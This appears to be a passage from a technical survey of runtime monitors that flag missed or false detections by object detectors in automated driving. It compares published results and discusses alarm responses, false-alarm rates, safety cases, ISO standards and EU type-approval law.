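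To test the filter, Keser and colleagues applied nine kinds of corruption to the Broden test images at severity 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how often each version of the model predicted the class correctly, in per cent:

| Corruption | Person, no filter | Person, filter | Car, no filter | Car, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 87 | 91 | 90 |
| Brightness | 34 | 86 | 65 | 89 |
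| Contrast | 33 | 86 | 52 | 87 |
| Saturation | 35 | 86 | 69 | 89 |
| Fog | 35 | 85 | 69 | 87 |
| Compression | 35 | 84 | 70 | 88 |
| Blur | 35 | 75 | 70 | 82 |
| Frost | 35 | 75 | 70 | 80 |
| Shot noise | 34 | 66 | 42 | 75 |
| Snow | 35 | 65 | 68 | 78 |

On clean images, the filter lowers accuracy by one or two percentage points. On corrupted images, it raises accuracy in every case, by up to 53 points. Oddly, accuracy for persons without the filter is between 33% and 35% under every corruption, even though snow and changes in brightness damage an image in very different ways. This suggests that the unfiltered model gave nearly the same answer to almost every corrupted image. A model that had seen some corrupted images during training might have been a more demanding comparison.

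The filter was designed for changes in colour, brightness and contrast, and it works best against them. It helps less with snow and shot noise, the grain typical of pictures taken in low light. In these conditions the model was wrong about people in roughly one case in three. A separate network does not depend on the detector's activations, but it uses the same camera image, so poor visibility can cause both the network and the detector to fail.

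### Results on COCO and KITTI

Keser and colleagues then used the model to monitor YOLOv5 on MS COCO and SqueezeDet, a small detector for road scenes, on KITTI. In the first test, an error was a "hallucinated" object, meaning a box that overlaps no hand-drawn box of the same class.

According to the labels, YOLOv5 hallucinated about 3,000 people. The monitor flagged 4% of them, or about 120, with a precision of 0.20 to 0.23. It flagged 12% of the hallucinated cars, with a precision of 0.26 to 0.35. The model had learned from Broden, and the team had not adapted it to COCO, the source of the crops.

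Keser and colleagues inspected more than 50 supposed hallucinations that the monitor had not flagged and found that most came from missing, inaccurate or inconsistent labels. In those cases YOLOv5 had detected a real person whom the annotators had left out, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm. Many of these labelling errors remained even in a corrected version of the COCO labels.

The true recall is therefore probably higher than 4%, but it may still be low. If four in five of the 2,880 unflagged boxes contained real persons and all 120 flagged boxes were hallucinations, there would be about 700 hallucinations, and the monitor would have found 17% of them. For recall to reach 50%, about 96% of the unflagged boxes would have to contain real persons that the labels missed.

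Label errors can distort tests of the body-part rule too. If the annotators and the detector both overlook a person but the monitor finds the person's arm, the evaluation counts the monitor's correct alarm as a false one. Keser and colleagues suggest also using their monitor to check the labels.

In the second test, badly placed boxes also counted as errors. To be correct, a car box had to overlap a hand-drawn box by at least 70% of the total area the two covered, and a pedestrian box by at least 50%. For KITTI, the team randomly split the images into two halves of about 3,700 each. They ran SqueezeDet on the first half, marked each of its boxes as correct or false, and fine-tuned a copy of the monitor on the image crops from these boxes. The KITTI results are for the dataset's "easy" setting.

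| Detector and data | Class | Fine-tuned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | Car | No | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | Pedestrian | No | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | Car | No | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | Car | Yes | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | Pedestrian | No | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | Pedestrian | Yes | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Fine-tuning raised the recall for pedestrians from 0.01 to 0.95 and lowered precision from 0.83 to 0.72, so more than a quarter of the alarms concerned correct boxes. Recall rose so much because fine-tuning changes the task. The original model decides whether a crop shows a pedestrian, so it raises no alarm when a box covers only half of a real one. The fine-tuned model decides whether the crop resembles SqueezeDet's known mistakes.

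This improvement makes the monitor less independent of the detector, because fine-tuning needs labelled failures of one detector on one kind of street. The fine-tuned version has not been shown to work with another detector. Keser and colleagues also do not report how accurate its part scores are after fine-tuning, so an engineer cannot be sure that its "arm" score still refers to arms. The test figures are hard to interpret. The paper does not give the base rate of false boxes on KITTI, and if they were common, a constant alarm might also have had a respectable precision. The random split may also have put similar frames from one drive into both halves.

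### Why a check on crops cannot find the woman

The four steps begin with a box drawn by the detector. If the detector draws none around the woman, there is no crop to classify, and the monitor never examines the place where she stands, however independent and robust it is. Keser and colleagues therefore tested only false detections and left missed ones to future work.

Crops cause difficulties even for objects that have a box. If a crop shows half a car, the box may be correct because the rest of the car is behind a tree or outside the picture, or the detector may have put the box in the wrong place. The crop alone does not show which. When a tree hides the middle of a car, some annotators draw one box around everything and others draw two. Keser and colleagues suggest including a margin around each box so that the classifier's input also includes some of the tree.

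To find missed objects, a separate model has to examine the whole image. It could search for limbs everywhere and supply its results to the body-part rule in place of the concept masks. This would keep the rule's readable alarms and remove its dependence on the detector's activations, but it would require running a second large network on every frame. Alternatively, Ferreira and colleagues describe a system that runs the detector on images from two cameras and treats an object detected in only one image as a possible miss. The second camera might have a view past the truck. In darkness both images are dark, so covering this case requires a different type of sensor, such as a laser scanner.

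A much simpler program can at least detect when the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the detector is right. Ferreira and colleagues report that ordinary image processing detects sensor defects, unusual lighting and bad weather well, including water drops on the lens. If the picture is too dark for the concept models to work, the monitor can report that it cannot check the body-part rule, rather than that the rule holds. Such programs do not recognise subtle changes in content, such as winter coats.

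### Monitors that learn from past failures

A monitor that learns from labelled failures can warn about errors that break no rule. If many misses occur in the dark, it can learn that dark images are risky. It can then warn about such an image even when the detector has missed both a person and all of their limbs, provided that the training data contain enough of these shared failures.

Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor is a network that takes two descriptions of each photograph. One consists of activations from three layers of YOLOv8, for small, medium and large objects. The other is a list of 768 numbers from the general-purpose network DINO. The monitor converts each description to 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. A small angle means the image is probably safe, and a large one triggers an alarm. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost never form a small angle, so the designers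 expect an alarm by default when the input is meaningless.

YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the COCO test photographs. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, YOLOv8 found 84.5%. The monitor does not improve any detections, so the gain comes entirely from setting difficult photographs aside. YOLOv8 still missed about 15% of the people in the accepted photographs.

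In the same study, a network that received only DINO's description and the same labels raised the figure to just 69.1%. A general description of the image was evidently not enough to predict this detector's mistakes, which supports Ferreira and colleagues' warning about complete independence. Replacing the angle with an ordinary small network reduced the result only slightly, to 83.7%, so combining the two descriptions matters more than how the monitor compares them.

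In their conclusion, Zimmermann and colleagues also claim about 85% for unfamiliar kinds of image, but their results do not support this. Across the study's six other collections, the detector found on average 34.2% of persons in accepted images, compared with 29.1% in all images. In the collection most relevant to driving, which contains rain, snow and fog, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure how long their monitor takes, but they expect the second network to add considerable delay.

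Yatbaz and colleagues monitor a laser-scan detector without a second large network. Their monitor describes each channel of activations by five statistics: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses these statistics from two layers in four successive frames, which span 1.5 seconds. The final network takes 0.16 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to collect the activations and compute the statistics.

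The monitor's AUC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 when it used a single frame. It was almost as good at predicting misses half a second ahead, though this may partly be because a miss often lasts several frames. At a recall of 80% it flagged half the frames in which the detector had missed nothing, and at 95% it flagged 76% of them. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend it as an additional signal that takes little compute, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

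The choice of layers had as much effect as the additional frames. Adding a third, later layer lowered the AUC to 0.692, and that layer alone reached only 0.637. Ferreira and colleagues likewise found that the best layers and methods in the literature vary by dataset, with no settled guidance on which to choose.

Yatbaz and colleagues flagged frames in which the detector's highest confidence score was low. This did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.436. They think this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and the highest of many scores is usually high. A learned monitor might also rely on the link between misses and crowded frames, and partly recognise busy streets instead of individual misses. Its alarms would still be useful on average, but they would give little reason to suspect any particular place.

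### What rules offer and where they fall short

The monitors in this comparison differ in what they require and in what an alarm contains:

| Monitor | Information it uses | Labelled failures for training | Content of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body-part rule | Boxes and activations of the detector | None | A place in the image and the body part found there |
| Keser and colleagues | Boxes and the image inside them | None, or the false boxes of one detector for fine-tuning | A box and a score for each part |
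| Zimmermann and colleagues | Activations and DINO's description of the image | About 58,000 photographs marked as safe or unsafe | One score for the image |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Activations from up to four frames | 22,507 frames, 3,040 of them with a miss | One score for the frame |

The published results do not show which of these monitors is best. Keser and colleagues' monitor flags false detections, while the two learned monitors from 2026 flag missed ones. The tests also used either everyday photographs or laser scans of traffic, which are not equally difficult.

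When the detector has drawn no box, only the body-part rule gives an engineer both a reason and a place to look, though the reason is no more reliable than the concept model.

Engineers can also build a rule-based check without collecting detector failures, though they still need some labelled errors to set the threshold and test the alarms. If they learn of one accident in which a detector missed a wheelchair user, they can write a rule that every occupied wheelchair must belong to a detected person, and train a concept model on ordinary photographs of occupied wheelchairs. A learned monitor would need many examples of the detector missing wheelchair users, which become harder to collect as detectors improve. It may also need new training data whenever developers update the detector.

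Learned monitors can use any pattern that accompanies failures, even one nobody has named. Ferreira and colleagues add that checks based on expert knowledge take considerable work for each new application and seem to raise more false alarms.

Using both kinds of monitor helps only to the extent that they fail on different errors. Suppose a rule monitor fails to flag 60% of the people the detector misses, and a learned monitor fails to flag 50%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 30%. If their failures overlap as much as possible, both fail on 50%, and the rule monitor adds nothing to recall. If their failures overlap as little as possible, both fail on 10%. The overlap is likely to be nearer the high end when both monitors read the same detector's activations. Engineers can measure it by running both monitors on the same labelled images and counting the missed people that neither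 flags.

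## Acting on alarms and using them in a safety case

An alarm can prevent an accident only if another program responds to it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms, which detect a likely failure and trigger a response that limits the harm. A suitable response depends on the suspected error and on how often such alarms are wrong.

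### Matching the response to the error

| Response | The detector may have missed a person | A reported person may not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or correct an output | No help, since there is no box to correct | Removes a false box, or a real pedestrian |
| Treat the place as possibly occupied | Keep the planned path away from it | Keep the box and plan around it |
| Consult another sensor | Search for an obstacle in that direction | Search for an obstacle inside the box |
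| Slow down | Ease off while further images arrive | Brake as for a real person until another sensor rules one out |
| Hand over control | Only if the driver has several seconds to react | Rarely worthwhile |
| Log the case | Store the image for review | Store the image for review |

Deleting suspicious boxes is the most dangerous of these responses, because most boxes that the person-has-parts rule flagged in the 2022 experiment contained real people. A car that deletes a correct box may hit someone, while one that keeps a false box may slow down for a coat on a stand. Automatic correction also barely improved accuracy on ROAD-R.

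After a suspected miss, the planning software can add a provisional obstacle where the alarm occurred. To place it, the software needs a distance, but a breach of the body-part rule gives only a position in the image. A forearm of a given size in the image could belong to a child nearby or an adult further away. A laser scanner can supply the distance and help identify false alarms. If it registers only a flat wall in that direction, the "arm" is probably part of a poster.

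Braking hard for every suspected miss would create another hazard, since the car behind may not stop in time. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, explain how ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, rates such hazards. The standard combines the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it into a level from A to D, D being the most critical. Some kinds of unintended braking are rated C. A monitor that can brake hard therefore needs much stricter development than one that only writes to a log.

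Slowing down a little is a less disruptive response, since a false alarm then delays the passengers by a few seconds. Slowing from 50 to 40 kilometres an hour shortens the car's braking distance from about 14 metres to about 9, assuming a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared.

Stopping isn't always safe either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of robot safety, notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a car at high speed on a motorway, and adds that at Level 4 and above on the usual scale of driving automation, the car cannot count on a human to take over. Where there is a driver, a handover takes time. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in five seconds,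 so a handover cannot help with a pedestrian who is already close.

The same survey recommends that engineers specify a response and a deadline for everything they monitor. For the body-part rule, such a specification might look like this, with invented values:

- Assumption: the detector reports every person within 30 metres of the planned path.
- Signal: the smoothed alarm score, ten times a second.
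- Threshold: a score of 0.2 in two of the last three frames.
- Response: slow to 30 kilometres an hour and query the laser scanner, starting within 0.1 seconds.
- End of the alarm: the planning software removes the provisional obstacle once the scanner has shown free space for one second.

Without the last item, a single poster could hold up the car indefinitely.

A scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) shows how short the deadline can be. A car approaches a stopped vehicle. After the detector misses the vehicle in nine successive frames, the tracking software loses it, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, the 14 misses take 1.4 seconds.

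### False alarms per hour

At ten frames a second, a detector processes 36,000 frames an hour. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1% of them, it produces 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. A rate of 0.1% is optimistic. Zimmermann and colleagues set their learned monitor's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would mean about 1,800 false alarms an hour.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring an alarm to persist for several frames before the system acts on it. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, three in a row would happen about once in 28,000 hours. In practice, the object that causes a false alarm usually stays in view, so the alarm can repeat. If each false alarm has an even chance of continuing into the next frame, the 36 false alarms an hour form about 18 runs. A quarter of these last at least three frames, which leaves 4.5 false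 alarms an hour.

Requiring an alarm to persist over several frames delays correct alarms and lowers recall. If the concept models find a limb of a person the detector missed in 80% of frames, independently each time, they have only a 51% chance of finding it in all of three given consecutive frames. Requiring only two of the three frames raises this to 90% but allows more false alarms.

The monitor can also ignore alarms far from the vehicle's path. This removes many persistent alarms, such as those from mannequins in shop windows. If one in ten of the 4.5 alarms remaining each hour is near the path, the rate falls to 0.45 an hour, or roughly one every two hours.

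The restricted region must include the places from which someone could reach the path in time to be hit. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres a second covers 2.8 metres in two seconds, almost the width of a lane. If the region covers only the lane, the monitor ignores a person on the kerb until they step off it. Aslam and colleagues calculate their region from the car's speed, steering angle, size and braking ability. Their monitor compares the objects that a camera-based and a laser-based detector report inside the region. In a test with a wooden dummy that only the laser-based detector found, the monitor reported a conflict when the dummy stood inside the region and none when it stood outside.

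Even at 0.45 an hour, false alarms may greatly outnumber correct ones. If the detector misses a pedestrian near the path once in 100 hours and the monitor catches every such miss, there are 45 false alarms for each correct one. This ratio is tolerable if the car only slows slightly and checks another sensor, but not if it makes an emergency stop each time.

Salvi and colleagues measure this trade-off with three numbers, each a share of all cases. The safety gain counts errors that raise an alarm, the residual hazard counts errors that do not, and the availability cost counts false alarms. They tested monitors that predict a detector's misses from conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. For misses in the car's path, the results included:

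| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Their own fuzzy rules | 0.00% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but only by raising a false alarm on three-quarters of the images. The paper's own monitor caught none, although the abstract claims that it improves safety more than other monitors do. The test had only about a dozen hazardous misses, so the safety-gain figures are very uncertain. Even an availability cost of 3.2% would mean about 1,150 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second.

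### What a monitor can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a top-level claim, for example that the risk of a shuttle bus hitting a pedestrian on a certain route in daylight is below a certain limit. Engineers break this claim down into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as test results. They also state the assumptions on which the argument depends.

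Salvi and colleagues give a simplified example for the stopped vehicle. They assume that a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, or 0.0022 times per frame. They estimate the detector's miss rate at 0.23 and assume that every miss causes a crash, which gives 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour. No authority would accept that rate. It is so high mainly because the calculation counts each missed frame as a crash, although a crash in their scenario takes 14 misses in a row. The example shows how to get from a detector's error rate to a risk on the road, and how much the result depends on the assumptions.

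A rule monitor can support some claims in such an argument but not others:

| Claim | Can a rule monitor support it? |
|---|---|
| The car slows down within 0.3 seconds when the concept models find a limb outside every person box | Yes, with tests of the whole chain from camera to brakes |
| In a given test, the monitor flagged 90 of 100 missed pedestrians | Yes, for that version of the detector and those conditions |
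| A known failure, such as a missed wheelchair user, now raises an alarm | Yes, if the test contains enough such cases |
| If there is no alarm, the detector has missed nobody | No, because many misses break no rule |
| The monitor will flag 90% of missed pedestrians on the road | No, because the road differs from the test |

A monitor's measured recall is only an estimate, even under unchanged conditions. If a monitor flags 90 of 100 missed pedestrians, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 95%. Roads also contain situations that no test covered. Aslam and colleagues note that in 2016 Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a lorry with white sides against a bright sky, after some 200 million kilometres of successful testing.

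Dario and colleagues explain that traditional safety monitors check properties that experts derive from a hazard analysis, and that rules about a network's raw activations are too opaque for this purpose. Concept models partly solve this problem by letting engineers write rules about arms and persons instead, which gives rule monitors an advantage as evidence. Schwalbe's thesis proposes a safety argument in which faulty internal logic is one of three main types of network error, alongside poor generalisation and lack of robustness. Rule checks provide evidence about faulty logic, both before release and at runtime.

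The output of runtime monitors is less useful for estimating risk. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine learning, criticises them for typically reporting only whether a constraint holds. A safety case needs the probability of a failure and the confidence in that estimate. A fuzzy alarm score is a degree of truth, so it provides neither.

### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

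The failure rates of the detector and the monitor can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. In that case, if the detector misses 2% of pedestrians and the monitor fails on 10%, only 0.2% of pedestrians are missed without an alarm, a tenfold improvement. But if the monitor fails on every pedestrian the detector misses, the rate stays at 2%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pedestrians in daylight and darkness, multiplying the two overall rates predicts 8 or 9 missed pedestrians without an alarm, but there were 41. The correct calculation is

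P(miss without an alarm) = P(detector misses) · P(no alarm, given a miss)

In the example, the second factor is 41 out of 68, or 60%, whereas across all pedestrians the concept models found no limb only 12.5% of the time.

A laser scanner or a separately trained network may make the failures of the detector and the check less dependent, but engineers still have to show this. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, requires developers to demonstrate that the risk of correlated failure is manageable when they combine several protective measures. In principle, they could instead count how often the detector misses a pedestrian and the check raises no alarm. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once per million pedestrians, they would need about 3 million independent encounters in which it never happens.

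### Standards and EU law

ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken circuit or a programming error. A detector that misses a woman behind a truck may have no fault in this sense. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because a specification or a component's performance is insufficient. Its chapter on the operation phase covers what to observe in the field and how to resolve problems found there. A second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

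Engineers should include a perception component in this analysis even if ISO 26262 gives it a low rating. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The feature received none of the standard's safety levels, A to D, because the driver remains responsible. But if its perception component wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs steering.

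ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), engineers use it with ISO 26262 and, for systems with complex sensors, also with ISO 21448. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists runtime monitoring of the AI's behaviour and performance among the life-cycle activities in ISO/PAS 8800. The document's chapter on measures during operation has sections on technical safety measures, field data and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. Its headings do not mention a specific monitoring method.

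According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this has not been done for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under limited conditions. Without such a target, engineers can measure a monitor's recall but cannot tell whether it is high enough.

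ISO standards are not laws, but authorities and customers may require them. In the European Union, a new type of car needs type approval, an authority's confirmation that it meets the legal requirements. Regulation 2019/2144, which has applied since July 2022, sets general safety requirements for type approval, including for automated vehicles. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, in force since September 2022, adds detailed rules for fully automated driving systems, including a requirement that manufacturers report on these systems in service.

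For vehicles under these laws, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, says that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components. The high-risk duties do not apply directly to these vehicles, so their start dates are not direct deadlines for a pedestrian monitor in a car.

### Keeping the monitor valid

A concept model's weights apply to particular channels in one layer of the detector. When developers retrain the detector, a channel that responded to sleeves may respond to tree trunks instead, even if the network's structure stays the same. The old weights then produce meaningless masks. If the masks are close to 0 everywhere, the body-part rule holds trivially and the alarms stop. A drop in alarms after an update can therefore mean either that the detector has improved or that the monitor no longer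 works.

After every detector update, engineers need to retrain the concept models, check their calibration and choose new thresholds. They also have to measure recall again, because the new detector misses different people. A new camera or image size can have similar effects, for instance by changing how much of a person fits into the 33-pixel smoothing window. Sensor recalibration and firmware updates may also invalidate earlier evidence, according to the 2026 survey of robot safety. It recommends analysing the effect of each change, so that a minor one needs only targeted tests.

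One quick test is to delete correct person boxes from the detector's output and count how often the monitor raises an alarm. This reveals a broken concept model without new labels. But it overestimates recall, because the limbs of people the detector had already found probably produced clear activations.

Logs from the road help engineers improve the models and the rules. For each alarm, the log should contain the image, the scores, the versions of the detector and monitor, the car's response and what happened next, so that a reviewer can determine the cause. The image becomes a training example for the detector if it missed a real object, or for the concept model if it mistook a branch for an arm. If the cause is an exception to the rule, engineers may need to change the rule. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar loop, in which logged violations help refine either the network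 or its specification.

Adding an exception to a rule can make the monitor overlook real detector misses. Suppose statues cause many false alarms, and an engineer exempts figures that have not moved for ten seconds. The monitor then also raises no alarm for a person who stands still that long at the kerb. Each changed rule therefore needs the same tests as a new one, including tests on real detector misses that the old version caught.

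Alarm logs leave out errors that broke no rule, so engineers also have to examine events such as sudden braking by the driver and a random sample of frames. A long period without accidents is weak evidence by itself, since it may be due to little driving, easy conditions or incomplete reporting.

### Evidence from use

The studies discussed here tested their monitors on recorded data, in simulation or in the laboratory. Aslam and colleagues used a stationary model car at one-eighth scale and left the response to alarms for future work. None of the studies tested a symbolic-rule monitor in a production vehicle, so they provide no evidence about how many false alarms per hour one would raise in traffic or how many accidents it would prevent.
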